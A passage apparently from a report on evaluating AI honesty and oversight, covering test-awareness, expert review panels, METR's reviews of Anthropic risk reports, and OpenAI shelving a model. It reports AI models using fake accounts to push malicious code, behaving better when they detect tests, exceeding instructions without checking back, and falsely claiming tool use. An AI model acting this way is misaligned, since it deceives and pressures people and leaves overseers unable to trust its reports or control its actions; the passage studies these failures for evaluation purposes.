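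A system may also behave better when it detects a test. During AISI's evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a harmful change into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or awareness of being tested.

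This problem affects the seven additions unequally. The hospital can test the reviewers by seeding errors after the chatbot has finished writing, so the chatbot has nothing to detect. But if the chatbot wrote its answers during an obvious test, even a perfect panel would be judging its best behaviour. Answers sampled from ordinary use would be better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related approach, a simulation of deployment built from the company's internal use of its coding tool, Codex.

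All of these procedures need domain experts. A physician has to write believable seeded errors, confirm the errors that the panel reports, and decide what the right answer was. If she shares a mistaken belief with the panel, the hospital will record a sound answer as an error. Where guidelines disagree or the evidence is thin, there may be no agreed answer to score against, in which case the hospital can only measure how often its experts agree.

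### What outside reviewers can see

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The staff knew the models well, but Anthropic was asking for their impressions, as OpenAI did with its testers in 2025.

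Anthropic's August 2026 report argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If someone had asked them only whether they agreed with the conclusion, their answer would have sounded like an endorsement of the whole report.

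The review had some of the independence that deception-literate evaluation calls for. Jurkovic and colleagues could criticise Anthropic openly, and they disclosed the terms on which they worked. But they described the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A domain expert who read only the public version would therefore have had too favourable a picture.

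The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The model may well have found real gaps, but its approval is weak evidence of whether it misleads people.

METR later had much more access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. This is a reasonable compromise between secrecy and scrutiny, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence.

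### A release that tests stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

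Evaluators can score tests like these by comparing a log of what the model did with what it had permission to do and what it later reported, without relying on how an answer strikes them. OpenAI had also tested the previous model for deception by giving it a broken search tool. If a model in that position claims to have looked something up, the claim is false however good the answer sounds, and a physician who read only the answer might never suspect it.

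Before the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI's only warning had been its testers' vague unease. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it had specific measurements and an earlier model to compare them with. The decision shows that such tests can stop a release even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It is much weaker evidence that a model that passes is honest, because the model may have recognised the tests or have a fault they do not cover.

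OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines alignment tests with close monitoring of a model while the company's own staff use it. Monitoring can catch faults that appear only in real work, as long as the monitors check what the model did instead of just accepting its account.
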